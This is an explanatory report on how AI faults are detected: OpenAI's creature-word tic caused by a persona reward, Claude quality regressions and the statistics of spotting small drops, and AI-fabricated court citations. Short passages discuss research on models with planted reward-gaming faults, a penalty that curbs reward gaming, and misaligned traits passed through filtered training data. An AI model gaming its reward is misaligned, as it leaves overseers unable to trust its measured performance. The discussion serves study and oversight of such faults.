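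OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and found "many" examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It doesn't say how many there were or which model had written them. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate. GPT-5.5 may also have been trained with the faulty Nerdy reward, since its training began before OpenAI knew the cause. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* states as fact that a feedback loop spread the habit, but OpenAI claims only that later training "can" spread a tic in this way.

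Retraining a model on its own answers doesn't always make a fault worse. In one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) retrained models with planted faults, such as a tendency to game their scoring, on only their most likely answer to each prompt. Despite the paper's title, this mostly weakened the faults. Training on only the most likely answers may remove a rare habit. If a developer instead keeps the highest-scoring answers, it also keeps whatever the scoring wrongly favours. The choice of answers may therefore matter more than the retraining itself, and OpenAI hasn't said how it chose them.

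### Too late for GPT-5.5

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 and measures the rise in creature words |
| By March 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.4, and a larger rise leads to a second analysis |
| Mid-March 2026 | OpenAI retires the Nerdy personality |
| Not published, but before OpenAI knew the cause | GPT-5.5 starts training |
| Late April 2026 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 |
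| 29 April 2026 | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

The detection and diagnosis lags depend on when OpenAI recognised the fault. If it did so with the November count, detection took a few weeks at most from GPT-5.1's release, and diagnosis took roughly four or five months. If OpenAI saw only a harmless quirk in November and recognised a fault when GPT-5.4 made it worse, detection took about four months and diagnosis took weeks. The total is the same either way, and it determines whether the next model gets the fault.

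To keep a fault out of the next model, developers have to find its cause before they settle that model's rewards and training data, well before its release. Suppose a company releases a model every twelve weeks and takes eight weeks to train each one. It has four weeks between a release and the start of the next training run, so a fault that takes ten weeks to explain will enter the next model, even though the company finds the cause two weeks before that model's release. If the company releases a model every six weeks, the next one is already in training when the current one comes out, so no investigation that starts with users' complaints can finish in time.

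If a fault takes longer to diagnose than the next model takes to arrive, the next model will therefore very likely have it too, and even a faster diagnosis may not prevent this. OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 within about half a year of GPT-5.1. A developer can still correct the data partway through training or repeat some of the work, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it considered doing so for GPT-5.5.

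OpenAI caught the fault in GPT-5.5 before release, but too late for anything except a patch. Its employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. OpenAI then added an instruction to Codex never to mention goblins, pigeons and the other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

PC Gamer called the instruction a band-aid that left the root cause alone, which is fair for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction for users who want the model to mention goblins. In ordinary use, GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, although the Nerdy personality was never available in GPT-5.5. OpenAI intended its changes to the reward and the data for later training, and its account includes no results from a later model.

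### If there had been no word to count

The creature words did hardly any harm, and OpenAI might have investigated a dangerous habit much sooner. They were also obvious once someone counted them, so the case isn't evidence that people can't judge AI output. A more serious fault with no telltale word could be harder to handle at every stage.

A model's overuse of a word can be hard to test for even when the tester knows the word. In late April an outside tester tried to bring out the habit with short questions and described the results in *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Asked ten times for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times and GPT-5.5 never did. The tester took such results as evidence that training had not caused the habit. But OpenAI had found the words in metaphors, and a model can overuse a word in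 metaphors without naming it as a favourite.

If the fault had instead been a slight tendency to sound too certain, OpenAI could not have counted it with a word search. It would have needed people or another model to grade the answers. A grader might catch 90 per cent of the faulty answers and wrongly flag 5 per cent of the good ones. It would then flag 5.85 per cent of all answers if 1 per cent had the fault, and 6.7 per cent if 2 per cent did. A doubling that would be obvious in a word count would raise the share of flagged answers by only about 15 per cent, which might easily pass for ordinary variation. Grading errors would also make the comparison that exposed the Nerdy reward less reliable, because OpenAI would not know for certain which answers had the fault.

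Cleaning the training data would be harder too. In a *Nature* study published in April 2026, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through data that never mentions it. A filter for creature words would not stop this kind of transmission. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They keep only the numbers and train a "student" model on them. The student sometimes becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. According to a Japanese-language summary from Nature Asia, students of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers even after the researchers had filtered out numbers with bad associations.

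It is unclear how often this happens in practice. Cloud and colleagues found it mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and they acknowledge that traits such as a favourite animal are simplistic, as Nature Asia reports. Nief and colleagues found the effect only when they trained a small add-on to the model, and it disappeared when they adjusted all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of answers with the system prompt used in its training, but in only 12.9 per cent with an empty one, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. They couldn't examine the training service on which Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish the details. The more likely danger is probably that reused answers contain a visible fault that nobody knows to look for.

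One possible safeguard doesn't require developers to identify the fault first. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty that grows as the model's answers under a chosen reference persona drift from its earlier answers. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut reward gaming from 42–55 per cent to at most 0.2 per cent under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. It might have kept the goblin words within the Nerdy persona. But if the reference persona has already inherited a fault from an earlier model, the penalty could preserve that fault too.

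## Drops in Claude's quality that users noticed before the tests did

When a chatbot gets slightly worse at everything, the change is harder to detect than OpenAI's goblins, which could be measured by counting a word. In August 2025 and again in March 2026, users complained that Claude had got worse while Anthropic's tests showed no clear problem. Both times the company investigated and found real faults.

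Anthropic's September 2025 report covers three faults in the servers that run Claude, and its April 2026 report covers three changes to Claude Code. None of the six altered the trained models. They affected models that Anthropic had already evaluated and released, so better pre-release tests of the models could not have caught them.

| Fault | Introduced | First complaints | Recognised | Corrected | Share affected |
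|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Early August | Between late August and 4 September | 4 September, on every platform by 18 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | Not stated | By 2 September | 2 September | Not stated |
| Error in choosing the next word | 25 or 26 August 2025 | Not stated | By 4 September | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Not stated |
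| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | Soon after release | By 7 April | 7 April | Not stated |
| Lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not stated | By 10 April | 10 April | Not stated, but only sessions left idle for over an hour |
| Length limits in the prompt | 16 April 2026 | Not stated | By 20 April | 20 April | Not stated |

The reports seldom include the date when complaints about a particular fault began, probably because users knew only that Claude seemed worse. Without traffic shares for 2026, outsiders can't work out how many people that year's changes affected.

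### The server faults of 2025

The routing fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misrouted many more. A user who reached the wrong server once was likely to reach it again with the next message. Some people therefore got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, and their reports seemed to contradict each other.

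The fault behind the stray Thai and Chinese characters also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected two Opus models for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

The error in choosing the next word had a longer history. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and picks at random among the more likely ones. In December 2024, Anthropic found that some servers occasionally dropped the most likely token, and it added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced the problem to calculations that used different levels of numerical precision. They corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. Without the workaround, the shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results.

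Anthropic says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A coding test that checks only the finished program will pass a model that writes a syntax error and then fixes it, even though a user would have seen the error and waited for the fix.

The faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to a traffic change that looked routine. The investigation was harder because Anthropic's privacy rules restrict engineers' access to conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback.

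Anthropic's tests missed the routing fault mainly because they weren't run continuously on the live system, where the misrouting happened. Even a test on live traffic might have missed it at first. If Claude normally solves 70 per cent of a set of tasks and 0.8 per cent of requests are misrouted, the score falls by at most 0.56 percentage points. The tests missed the corrupted output because they didn't cover that kind of error.

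The next-word error is also best classed as a mismatch of conditions. It appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of requests processed together, and it could change when engineers switched on debugging tools. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes Mike Hearn, a commenter on the forum Hacker News, criticising "the apparent absence of unit tests", meaning small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such a check might have caught this bug, but only if it ran on the right hardware in the right configuration.

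### The product changes of 2026

Anthropic's tests did detect a drop in quality from the first change of 2026, which made medium the default reasoning effort in Claude Code. Reasoning effort controls how long Claude thinks before it answers or acts. Anthropic made the change because Claude sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that Claude Code seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had led to "slightly lower intelligence" and much less delay on most tasks. The company told users about the change in a dialog box and let them switch back, but most kept the new default.

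The choice of the medium setting comes closest to a decision error, although the report doesn't mention anyone who objected before release. The users who complained disagreed with Anthropic about how much quality was worth giving up for speed; they had not found something its tests missed. Around 6 April, Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code and posts on Hacker News as bcherny, was still calling the medium setting a "sweet spot" for most users. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and later called it "the wrong tradeoff".

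The reversal may not have reached everyone that day. According to VentureBeat, the public list of changes for 7 April showed a higher default for business customers and people who paid by usage through Anthropic's API. VentureBeat's summary doesn't mention individual subscribers, and Anthropic's report gives one date without distinguishing between groups.

Claude lost its earlier reasoning because of a bug in an update meant to save users money. Claude Code normally keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each change to the code. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour away. The bug caused it to be deleted again on every later turn, so Claude kept working with less and less record of its plans.

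Code reviewers missed the bug, and so did staff who tested the product. Some of them used a build for testing new features instead of the one customers had. Even when staff tested the customers' version, an unrelated display change suppressed the bug in most sessions. Anthropic says it needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Under the length limits, Claude was to write at most 25 words between tool calls (steps such as opening a file or running a command) and at most 100 words in final answers, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested this instruction internally for several weeks, saw no decline, and released it alongside Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

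### How many tasks it takes to see a small drop

To tell a small decline from chance, a company may need thousands of tasks. Suppose an old version of a model solves 70 per cent of tasks and a new one solves 67 per cent. If a company tests them on separate random sets of tasks, it needs this many for each version:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.67 × 0.33) / 0.03² ≈ 3,750

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the drop if it is real. The middle bracket measures how much pass-or-fail results vary by chance. Because the formula divides by the square of the drop, detecting a drop half as large takes about four times as many tasks. With 500 tasks per version, the company would detect the three-point drop about one time in six.

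Testing both versions on the same tasks can greatly reduce the number of tasks needed. Neither version can then score lower because it happened to get harder tasks, and only tasks that one version solves and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose the old version alone solves 6.5 per cent of the tasks and the new one alone solves 3.5 per cent. The drop is still three points, but the results differ on only 10 per cent of tasks, so the test needs 2.8² × (0.10 − 0.03²) / 0.03², or about 860 tasks.

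| Share of tasks on which the versions disagree | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 43%, as if their results were unrelated | 3,750 |
| 20% | 1,730 |
| 10% | 860 |

For pass-or-fail results like these, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends McNemar's test, which compares the two kinds of disagreement.

Some disagreements are also due to luck, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Averaging several attempts reduces this noise. In a worked example in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), making ten attempts per question instead of one cut the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. In controlled experiments, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that combining pairing with averaging could reveal differences several times smaller.

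A test's standard error may be larger than its developers think. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the true standard error is twice the reported one, a test needs four times as many tasks to be as sensitive as its developers believe.

### The 3 per cent drop

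After the complaints, Anthropic removed individual lines from Claude Code's system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations to see what each line did. One evaluation showed that the length limits caused a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the limits in its 20 April release.

The report doesn't state how many tasks that evaluation contained, or whether the 3 per cent drop was in percentage points or relative to the earlier score. Both affect how hard the drop was to detect. A relative fall of 3 per cent from a score of 70, for example, is 2.1 points. Detecting it would take about 7,600 tasks per version if each version were tested on a separate set.

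A drop in one evaluation is weak evidence by itself if many others showed no drop. If a company runs 20 unrelated tests on a harmless change, each with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 per cent. The evidence is stronger here because both models showed the drop. Restoring the old prompt also had little downside, so Anthropic was right not to wait for proof.

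The original tests may have missed the harm from the length limits because they lacked the affected tasks (a coverage gap) or included too few of them (a sampling gap). Anthropic says only that the later set of tests was broader. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, 2026) compared several model versions and found evidence that tests aimed at specific risks can reveal declines that overall scores miss. For example, if one task in ten gets ten points worse and the rest stay the same, the overall score falls by only one point.

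InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* mentions a Reddit user who said the length instructions were still in the prompt after their announced removal. If the user was right, the correction date in Anthropic's report is too early for at least some users.

### What users measured in April 2026

On 2 April Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, filed a detailed complaint about Claude Code. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) reproduces the analysis behind it, which Claude wrote from the user's logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. Claude read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February, but only 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2 to 33.7 per cent.

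These changes are large, and they matter because a programmer who edits code without reading it will probably break something. But the early period is a weak baseline. The published percentages imply that it had about 1,200 edits, compared with nearly 15,000 in the later one. The ratio had also dropped from 21.8 to 6.3 between the first two weeks, before the supposed decline began. Meanwhile, the user went from running at most three sessions at once to five or ten or more, across more projects, so the work had changed too.

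The dates of the causes Anthropic identified fit the decline in the logs poorly, although InfoQ writes that the symptoms "align closely" with those causes. The decline began in mid-February, before any of the three changes. The reasoning bug appeared after the main comparison period ended, and the length limits came after the logs ended. The remaining change lowered the default effort, but the analysis's author wrote on Hacker News that effort had been set to the maximum. If that setting applied throughout, the lower default can't explain the decline either.

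Cherny pointed to another change on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 began to decide for itself how long to think. He said this worked better across the board. In a follow-up, he described five transcripts from another user, whose requests had all used high effort. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He suspected that the new mode was giving some turns too little reasoning, but the same user said that turning it off didn't solve the problem. The April report doesn't list the new mode as a cause, so Anthropic may have ruled it out or left part of the decline unexplained.

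The most widely shared benchmark result was much weaker evidence of a decline. On 12 April BridgeMind, which runs a test for invented facts, announced that Opus 4.6 had fallen from 83.3 to 68.3 per cent accuracy. According to VentureBeat, Paul Calcraft, a software and AI researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. On the six tasks common to both runs, the score had fallen from 87.6 to 85.4 per cent, which could easily be chance.

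Marginlab, which says it has no ties to AI developers, had set up a daily test of Claude Code in response to Anthropic's 2025 report. On 6 April, the user StanAngeloff noted that a tracker of Claude Code's performance, apparently Marginlab's, showed "Nominal" at the height of the complaints. The test could easily have missed a modest decline. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, it runs 50 programming tasks a day, and a change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be significant. The threshold falls to 4.8 points over a week (350 runs) and 2.3 points over a month (1,400 runs).

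At that pace, the test would have completed only about 200 runs in the four days that the length limits lasted, enough to flag a drop of roughly seven points. The test would also miss a drop exactly at the threshold about half the time. A benchmark that runs its tasks without long breaks would never trigger the reasoning bug, however many tasks it used.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline*, cites a 47 per cent drop in code quality reported by the head of the security company TrustedSec. That figure combines defects, security problems and completion rates, so it is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3 per cent. Veracode, another security company, found vulnerabilities in 52 per cent of tasks done by Opus 4.7, against 51 per cent for the older Opus 4.1. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence of whether Claude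 Code got worse in March.

### What a complaint is worth

In both 2025 and 2026, Anthropic had trouble telling the first complaints from normal variation. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose a service with a million users gets about 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100. If a fault affects 1 per cent of users and one in a hundred of them complains, it adds 100 complaints, which could be normal variation. If the fault spreads to 16 per cent of users, it adds 1,600, which would be easy to notice. This may be why Anthropic was slow to act on the routing fault before it worsened on 29 August.

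A rise in complaints doesn't prove that anything has changed. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions habituation, in which people get used to a tool that once amazed them and start to notice its flaws. A commenter under bcherny's post said that people had made such complaints since GPT-4 without producing evidence, although they had their old conversations to compare. Someone who reads a viral post about Claude's decline may blame the next bad answer on that decline, so the complaints that follow such a post aren't all independent observations.

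The same discussion includes people who reported a decline while using Claude through other companies' programs. Anthropic says its API was unaffected in 2026, so these users should not have encountered any of the three faults. They may have been mistaken, or another fault that the report doesn't cover may have affected them.

Outsiders can't easily establish that nothing changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to look for changes by repeatedly requesting a single token from a model and recording the probabilities it assigned. A clear shift in those probabilities suggests that the provider has altered something. The study monitored 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes are "pervasive". It had no confirmed list of real changes to check against, and a shift in probabilities doesn't show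 whether the answers got better or worse.

Users were better at noticing the decline than at explaining it. Many accused Anthropic of secretly weakening Claude to save computing power, which the company denied. The suspicion was understandable, because all three changes of 2026 were meant to make Claude process or write less text. But Anthropic said it made them to address delays, usage limits and wordiness. It admitted to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, but that doesn't show that its stated reasons were false.

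On 11 April, according to VentureBeat, an Anthropic employee said the company had found no evidence for the strongest claims of a drop in quality. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug the day before. The employee's statement may still have been accurate, because the strongest claims went well beyond forgetfulness, but a user who had just lost a week to that bug would have had good reason to feel dismissed.

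The most useful complaints were specific. Anthropic credits people who sent feedback from inside the program or posted examples that its staff could reproduce. Unlike general complaints about Claude's quality, however numerous, a transcript can show what went wrong on a particular turn.

These episodes are also some evidence that people can still judge AI output, at least when they use it for work they know well. Programmers have an advantage because bad code often fails when they run it. A user quoted by InfoQ warned that in automated work, a drop in quality may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

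### The promises of 2025 and the faults of 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous tests on its live systems, and better tools for investigating complaints without compromising privacy. The 2026 report suggests some progress with the servers. Anthropic says it could immediately confirm that the API and the systems that run the model were unaffected, whereas in 2025 it took weeks to find the server faults.

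The improvements protected Claude Code less well. The length limits passed several weeks of tests, and some staff were using a different version from customers. But Anthropic's 2025 promises concerned the systems that serve Claude, and it could have kept them all without testing every change to Claude Code's prompt or settings.

In April 2026 Anthropic promised to have more employees use the exact public version and to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt. It also promised a more gradual release for any change that might reduce intelligence. These measures directly address the length limits, although the tests still need enough tasks to detect a drop of a few points.

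Anthropic is relying partly on automated code review to catch bugs like the reasoning bug. When Anthropic had its models review the faulty code with all the relevant files, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not. That is encouraging, but a test on one known bug can't show how many others the reviewer would catch or how often it would raise false alarms.

The lower effort setting is harder to guard against, because Anthropic already had a test result that correctly suggested a drop in quality. A gradual release would have helped only if the company had treated early complaints as a reason to stop.

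## Invented citations in court filings

An invented court case is much easier to expose than a slight decline in Claude's performance, which took Anthropic's engineers weeks to confirm, because anyone can look up the citation and see that the case doesn't exist. Even so, courts worldwide have issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material made up by AI, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), a guide from the non-profit Free Law Project.

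An invented citation reaches a judge after two evaluations fail, first the developer's and then the user's. Companies release chatbots that they know sometimes invent sources, a fault usually called hallucination, and leave users to catch the invented ones.

The second evaluation is the lawyer's. By filing a brief, a lawyer releases it and, under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into its legal claims. In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court held that lawyers must at least read the decisions they cite. A lawyer who tries to read an invented decision will discover that it doesn't exist, however the developer tested the chatbot.

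### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. On 1 March 2023, his lawyers filed a response citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had made up.

In *Mata v. Avianca*, Steven Schwartz wrote the filing, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had checked it for grammatical errors and "flow" but had read none of the cases it cited. Schwartz did try to look up one of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", and couldn't find it. He told the court he had assumed that ChatGPT was getting the case from somewhere and that the case might be unpublished or hard to access.

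Schwartz's search correctly found no such case, but he explained the result away because he believed the program couldn't fabricate cases. His mistake was closer to a decision error than to a judgement error. His testimony suggests that he searched before the March filing, although Castel notes that he may have meant a later submission in April.

Avianca's lawyers wrote on 15 March that they couldn't locate most of the cases. The court looked for them too, and on 11 April it ordered LoDuca to supply copies. He supplied excerpts of fake opinions. Castel called the legal analysis in one of them, "Varghese", "gibberish". The opinion starts with a claim over one man's death, switches to another man's complaint about an overbooked flight, and breaks off without a conclusion.

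The opponents noticed the problem within two weeks, and the court had good reason to suspect it within six. Finding the cause took about six more weeks because the lawyers didn't start telling the truth until 25 May. Castel writes that the record would have looked quite different if they had told the truth in March or April.

### Fourteen of sixty cases

By 2025 lawyers had plenty of warning about invented citations. The toy company Flycatcher had sued a group of businesses for trademark infringement. On 20 June Steven Feldman, the lawyer for one of those businesses, Affable Avenue, filed a brief asking the court to dismiss the claims. Fourteen of the 60 cases he cited did not exist.

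Joel MacMull, who represented another defendant, spotted the errors within two days. He emailed Feldman a list of at least 13 invented cases and 8 real ones that didn't contain the words Feldman had quoted. Feldman replied that he couldn't verify some citations because he had given up an expensive research subscription. He asked MacMull to run a new draft for him, which MacMull took as a request to check the citations. MacMull refused, and on 26 June he told the court.

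In *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, Judge Failla tried to reconstruct how Feldman had checked the brief. Feldman could have used the main legal databases at a bar association library, but said he didn't have the time. Instead he ran some of the arguments through vLex, a research service with AI features, then used Paxton AI, a citation checker, and finally "ran it through AI" again. He admitted that he had not fully checked the citations himself.

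These three rounds probably either caught very few of the false citations or kept missing the same ones. If each had independently caught half, one in eight would have survived all three. The 14 that remained would then mean the first draft had 112, nearly twice the number of cases in the finished brief. Feldman said the software had introduced the errors. Failla found his account incoherent and concluded that AI had generated the citations and that Feldman had never properly verified them.

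Several AI reviews can all miss the same invented case, since a program that rates it as plausible once may well do so again. Searching a collection of real decisions avoids this problem, as long as the person searching accepts the result.

The court ordered Feldman to explain himself. In his response, filed on 11 July, he compared legal writing to the work of scribes in the libraries of Ashurbanipal. He also attributed a passage to *Mata v. Avianca* that does not appear in that decision and came from a 2023 article about it.

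On 18 July the court warned him that using new technology did not excuse him from verifying the cases he cited. On 8 August he submitted a proposed reply brief that cited another nonexistent case, "Himmelstein v. Comcast". He had meant a different Himmelstein case, which he had cited in an earlier letter.

Affable lost the case because of its lawyer's conduct when Failla entered default judgment against it on 5 February 2026, with damages still to be set. She acknowledged that the sanction was extraordinary but thought Feldman's repeated misconduct was too. Courts generally hold clients to what their lawyers do, so Affable bore the heaviest consequence of Feldman's failure to make a check the company could reasonably have expected.

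In October Failla also ordered Feldman to pay MacMull's fees and costs of $38,877.59, according to National Law Review (2026). MacMull had asked for $43,086.59, but Failla reduced the fees by a tenth, largely because Feldman practised alone and had limited means. She rejected the argument that MacMull's work had been unnecessary, because courts depend on lawyers to report the other side's false citations.

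Detection took three days at most, since Feldman replied to MacMull's list on 23 June. He could have withdrawn the brief that day, but it stayed on the court's docket for seven and a half months. Fast detection did almost nothing for his client because Feldman, who was best placed to correct the fault, didn't correct it.

### Reviews that left out the cases

A firm of roughly 440 lawyers made a similar mistake in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, an Illinois case described in Mondaq's *AI Court Filing Sanctions*. A partner had used ChatGPT to draft part of a brief. She said she knew that AI could hallucinate but not that it could invent case law, and she expected other partners to review her work. They did, but the lead lawyer said he didn't think his final review included checking the cases.

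After the opponents pointed out an invented case, the firm apologised and attributed it to one lawyer's failure to verify a citation. The lead lawyer stressed that this was one citation in a brief with 58 cases. The opponents then found fourteen places where the brief cited cases for claims that weren't in them, including made-up quotations and holdings. They also found hallucinations in two earlier filings. In December 2025 the court fined the firm $50,000 and one lawyer another $10,000. It was most critical of what the lawyers did after they'd had time to find and disclose the errors.

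The firm called its investigation "exhaustive", but its opponents found far more errors. They had a stronger motive to look, and they hadn't written the brief. The firm's size didn't prevent the errors either, because several people can review a document without any of them opening the cited cases.

A clerk caught false citations in the first draft of a brief in Louisiana, but that did not make the next draft safe.

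### Errors that got past the court

The opposing party and the judge are the last people likely to catch a false citation before it affects a ruling, and sometimes they miss it too. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court vacated an order in which a judge had sided with a party that apparently relied on cases invented by AI. Belanger (2025) describes it in *It's "frighteningly likely" many US courts will overlook AI errors, expert says* as seemingly the first known ruling of its kind.

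In *Payne v. State*, a 2026 Georgia case, an invented citation again got past a court. In Québec, one got past an arbitrator, whose award was later annulled. Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of these cases, which also includes a decision from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India. The entry lists four invented cases and names a judge as the person who used AI.

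The other side can challenge a false citation in a brief. But once a judge relies on it, the losing party has to obey the order or appeal, which takes time and money. The known examples mostly come from parties who challenged the ruling, so they can't show how many others complied with one based on an invented case.

Courts also don't always investigate. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal court in Kansas warned a man who was representing himself but didn't establish whether his brief contained invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through PelAIkan, a citation checker he developed, and reports that it found at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. He has an interest in showing that his program works, but the example suggests that courts can miss some errors even when they suspect them.

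### The number of recorded cases

Charlotin started his database in April 2025 to find out whether hallucinations were really a problem for courts. It has grown quickly.

| Date | Decisions listed |
|---|---|
| 9 June 2025 | 149 |
| 16 December 2025 | 690 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| 11 August 2026 | 1,870 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The first two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Vaquill AI (2026), a legal software company, took the October figure from the database's own page, and 1,492 of the cases in that count were in the United States. The newest figure comes from Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

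This total can fall only if Charlotin deletes entries, so the number of new cases per quarter is more informative. That number fell during 2026 from 462 to 435 and then 376. Robert reports 117 new cases for the fourth quarter up to late November, a pace that would give about 200 for the whole quarter. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools.

Earlier in the year, Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) used the same database to conclude that the problem was accelerating, because American courts had 574 cases in the first half of 2026 and only 526 in all of 2025. Those figures are compatible with a decline that began in the spring, which a comparison of half-year and full-year totals would not show.

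The counts for the most recent quarters will probably rise as the records are completed. Cases from before October now total 2,217, but the whole database listed only 2,184 on 10 October, so Charlotin must have added at least 33 pre-October decisions since then. The decline between the first and third quarters would disappear only if he added 86 more cases from the third quarter than from the first. That seems a lot, so the decline in recorded cases is probably real but smaller than the current figures suggest.

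Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, is limited mainly to decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and he says it doesn't cover all fake citations. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached its total of 100 by including suspected cases. Charlotin's coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to get, so the two totals can't show whether American lawyers are more careless than British ones.

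The entries are fairly reliable, judging by a study of American lawyers published by Stanford CIS (2025), a centre at Stanford Law School. Its author, Riana Pfefferkorn, started with 117 entries and removed only three, one because it was a duplicate and two because they in fact involved people without a lawyer.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Even a perfect list of decisions wouldn't show how often AI invents a case. The number of recorded cases is the product of six things:

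*recorded cases = filings × share using AI × share with fabrications × share left unchecked × share noticed × share written up*

Each share applies to what remains after the previous step. Only the third share depends mainly on the AI model. The table uses invented numbers to show what can happen when people use AI more while the models improve.

| Factor | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
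| Filings | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Share using AI | 10% | 40% |
| Share of those with fabrications | 5% | 2% |
| Share of those left unchecked | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those noticed | 10% | 10% |
| Share of those written up | 50% | 50% |
| Recorded cases | 500 | 800 |

In the second year, the models invent cases 60 per cent less often, but the number of invented cases rises by 60 per cent because four times as many filings use AI.

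An analysis reported by *Nature* tested 20 models on prompts that had once exposed known faults and found that new models almost never invent academic sources. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* also quotes Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher, who says that fabricated references in scientific papers have increased since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review, and it didn't test legal citations.

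The formula also complicates Charlotin's explanation for the recent decline. If the models stayed the same after the second year but judges wrote up only a quarter of the fabrications that came to light, the count would fall from 800 to 400. Judges might well stop describing an error that has become routine. Lawyers may also have become more careful after seeing others lose cases and pay fines. Better models are a plausible reason for fewer recorded cases, but the count alone can't separate their effect from these other causes.

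eDiscovery Today considered whether the earlier growth might just mean that people had got better at finding cases. It objected that better searching should also have turned up many more from 2023 and 2024. This is a reasonable argument against crediting everything to the search, but a fabrication that no judge noticed in 2023 left no decision for a researcher to find later.

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* tries to estimate how often AI fabrications appear in court cases. Clio, which sells software to law firms, divides about 40 million American cases filed since the start of 2023 by the roughly 955 with documented fabrications, and gets one in 41,000. It warns that this includes only errors that somebody caught. The calculation also counts every case in which nobody used AI. If one case in ten involved AI and courts documented one fabrication in twenty, the rate among cases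 that used AI would be 200 times higher, or about one in 200. Those two shares are guesses, as nobody has good figures for them.

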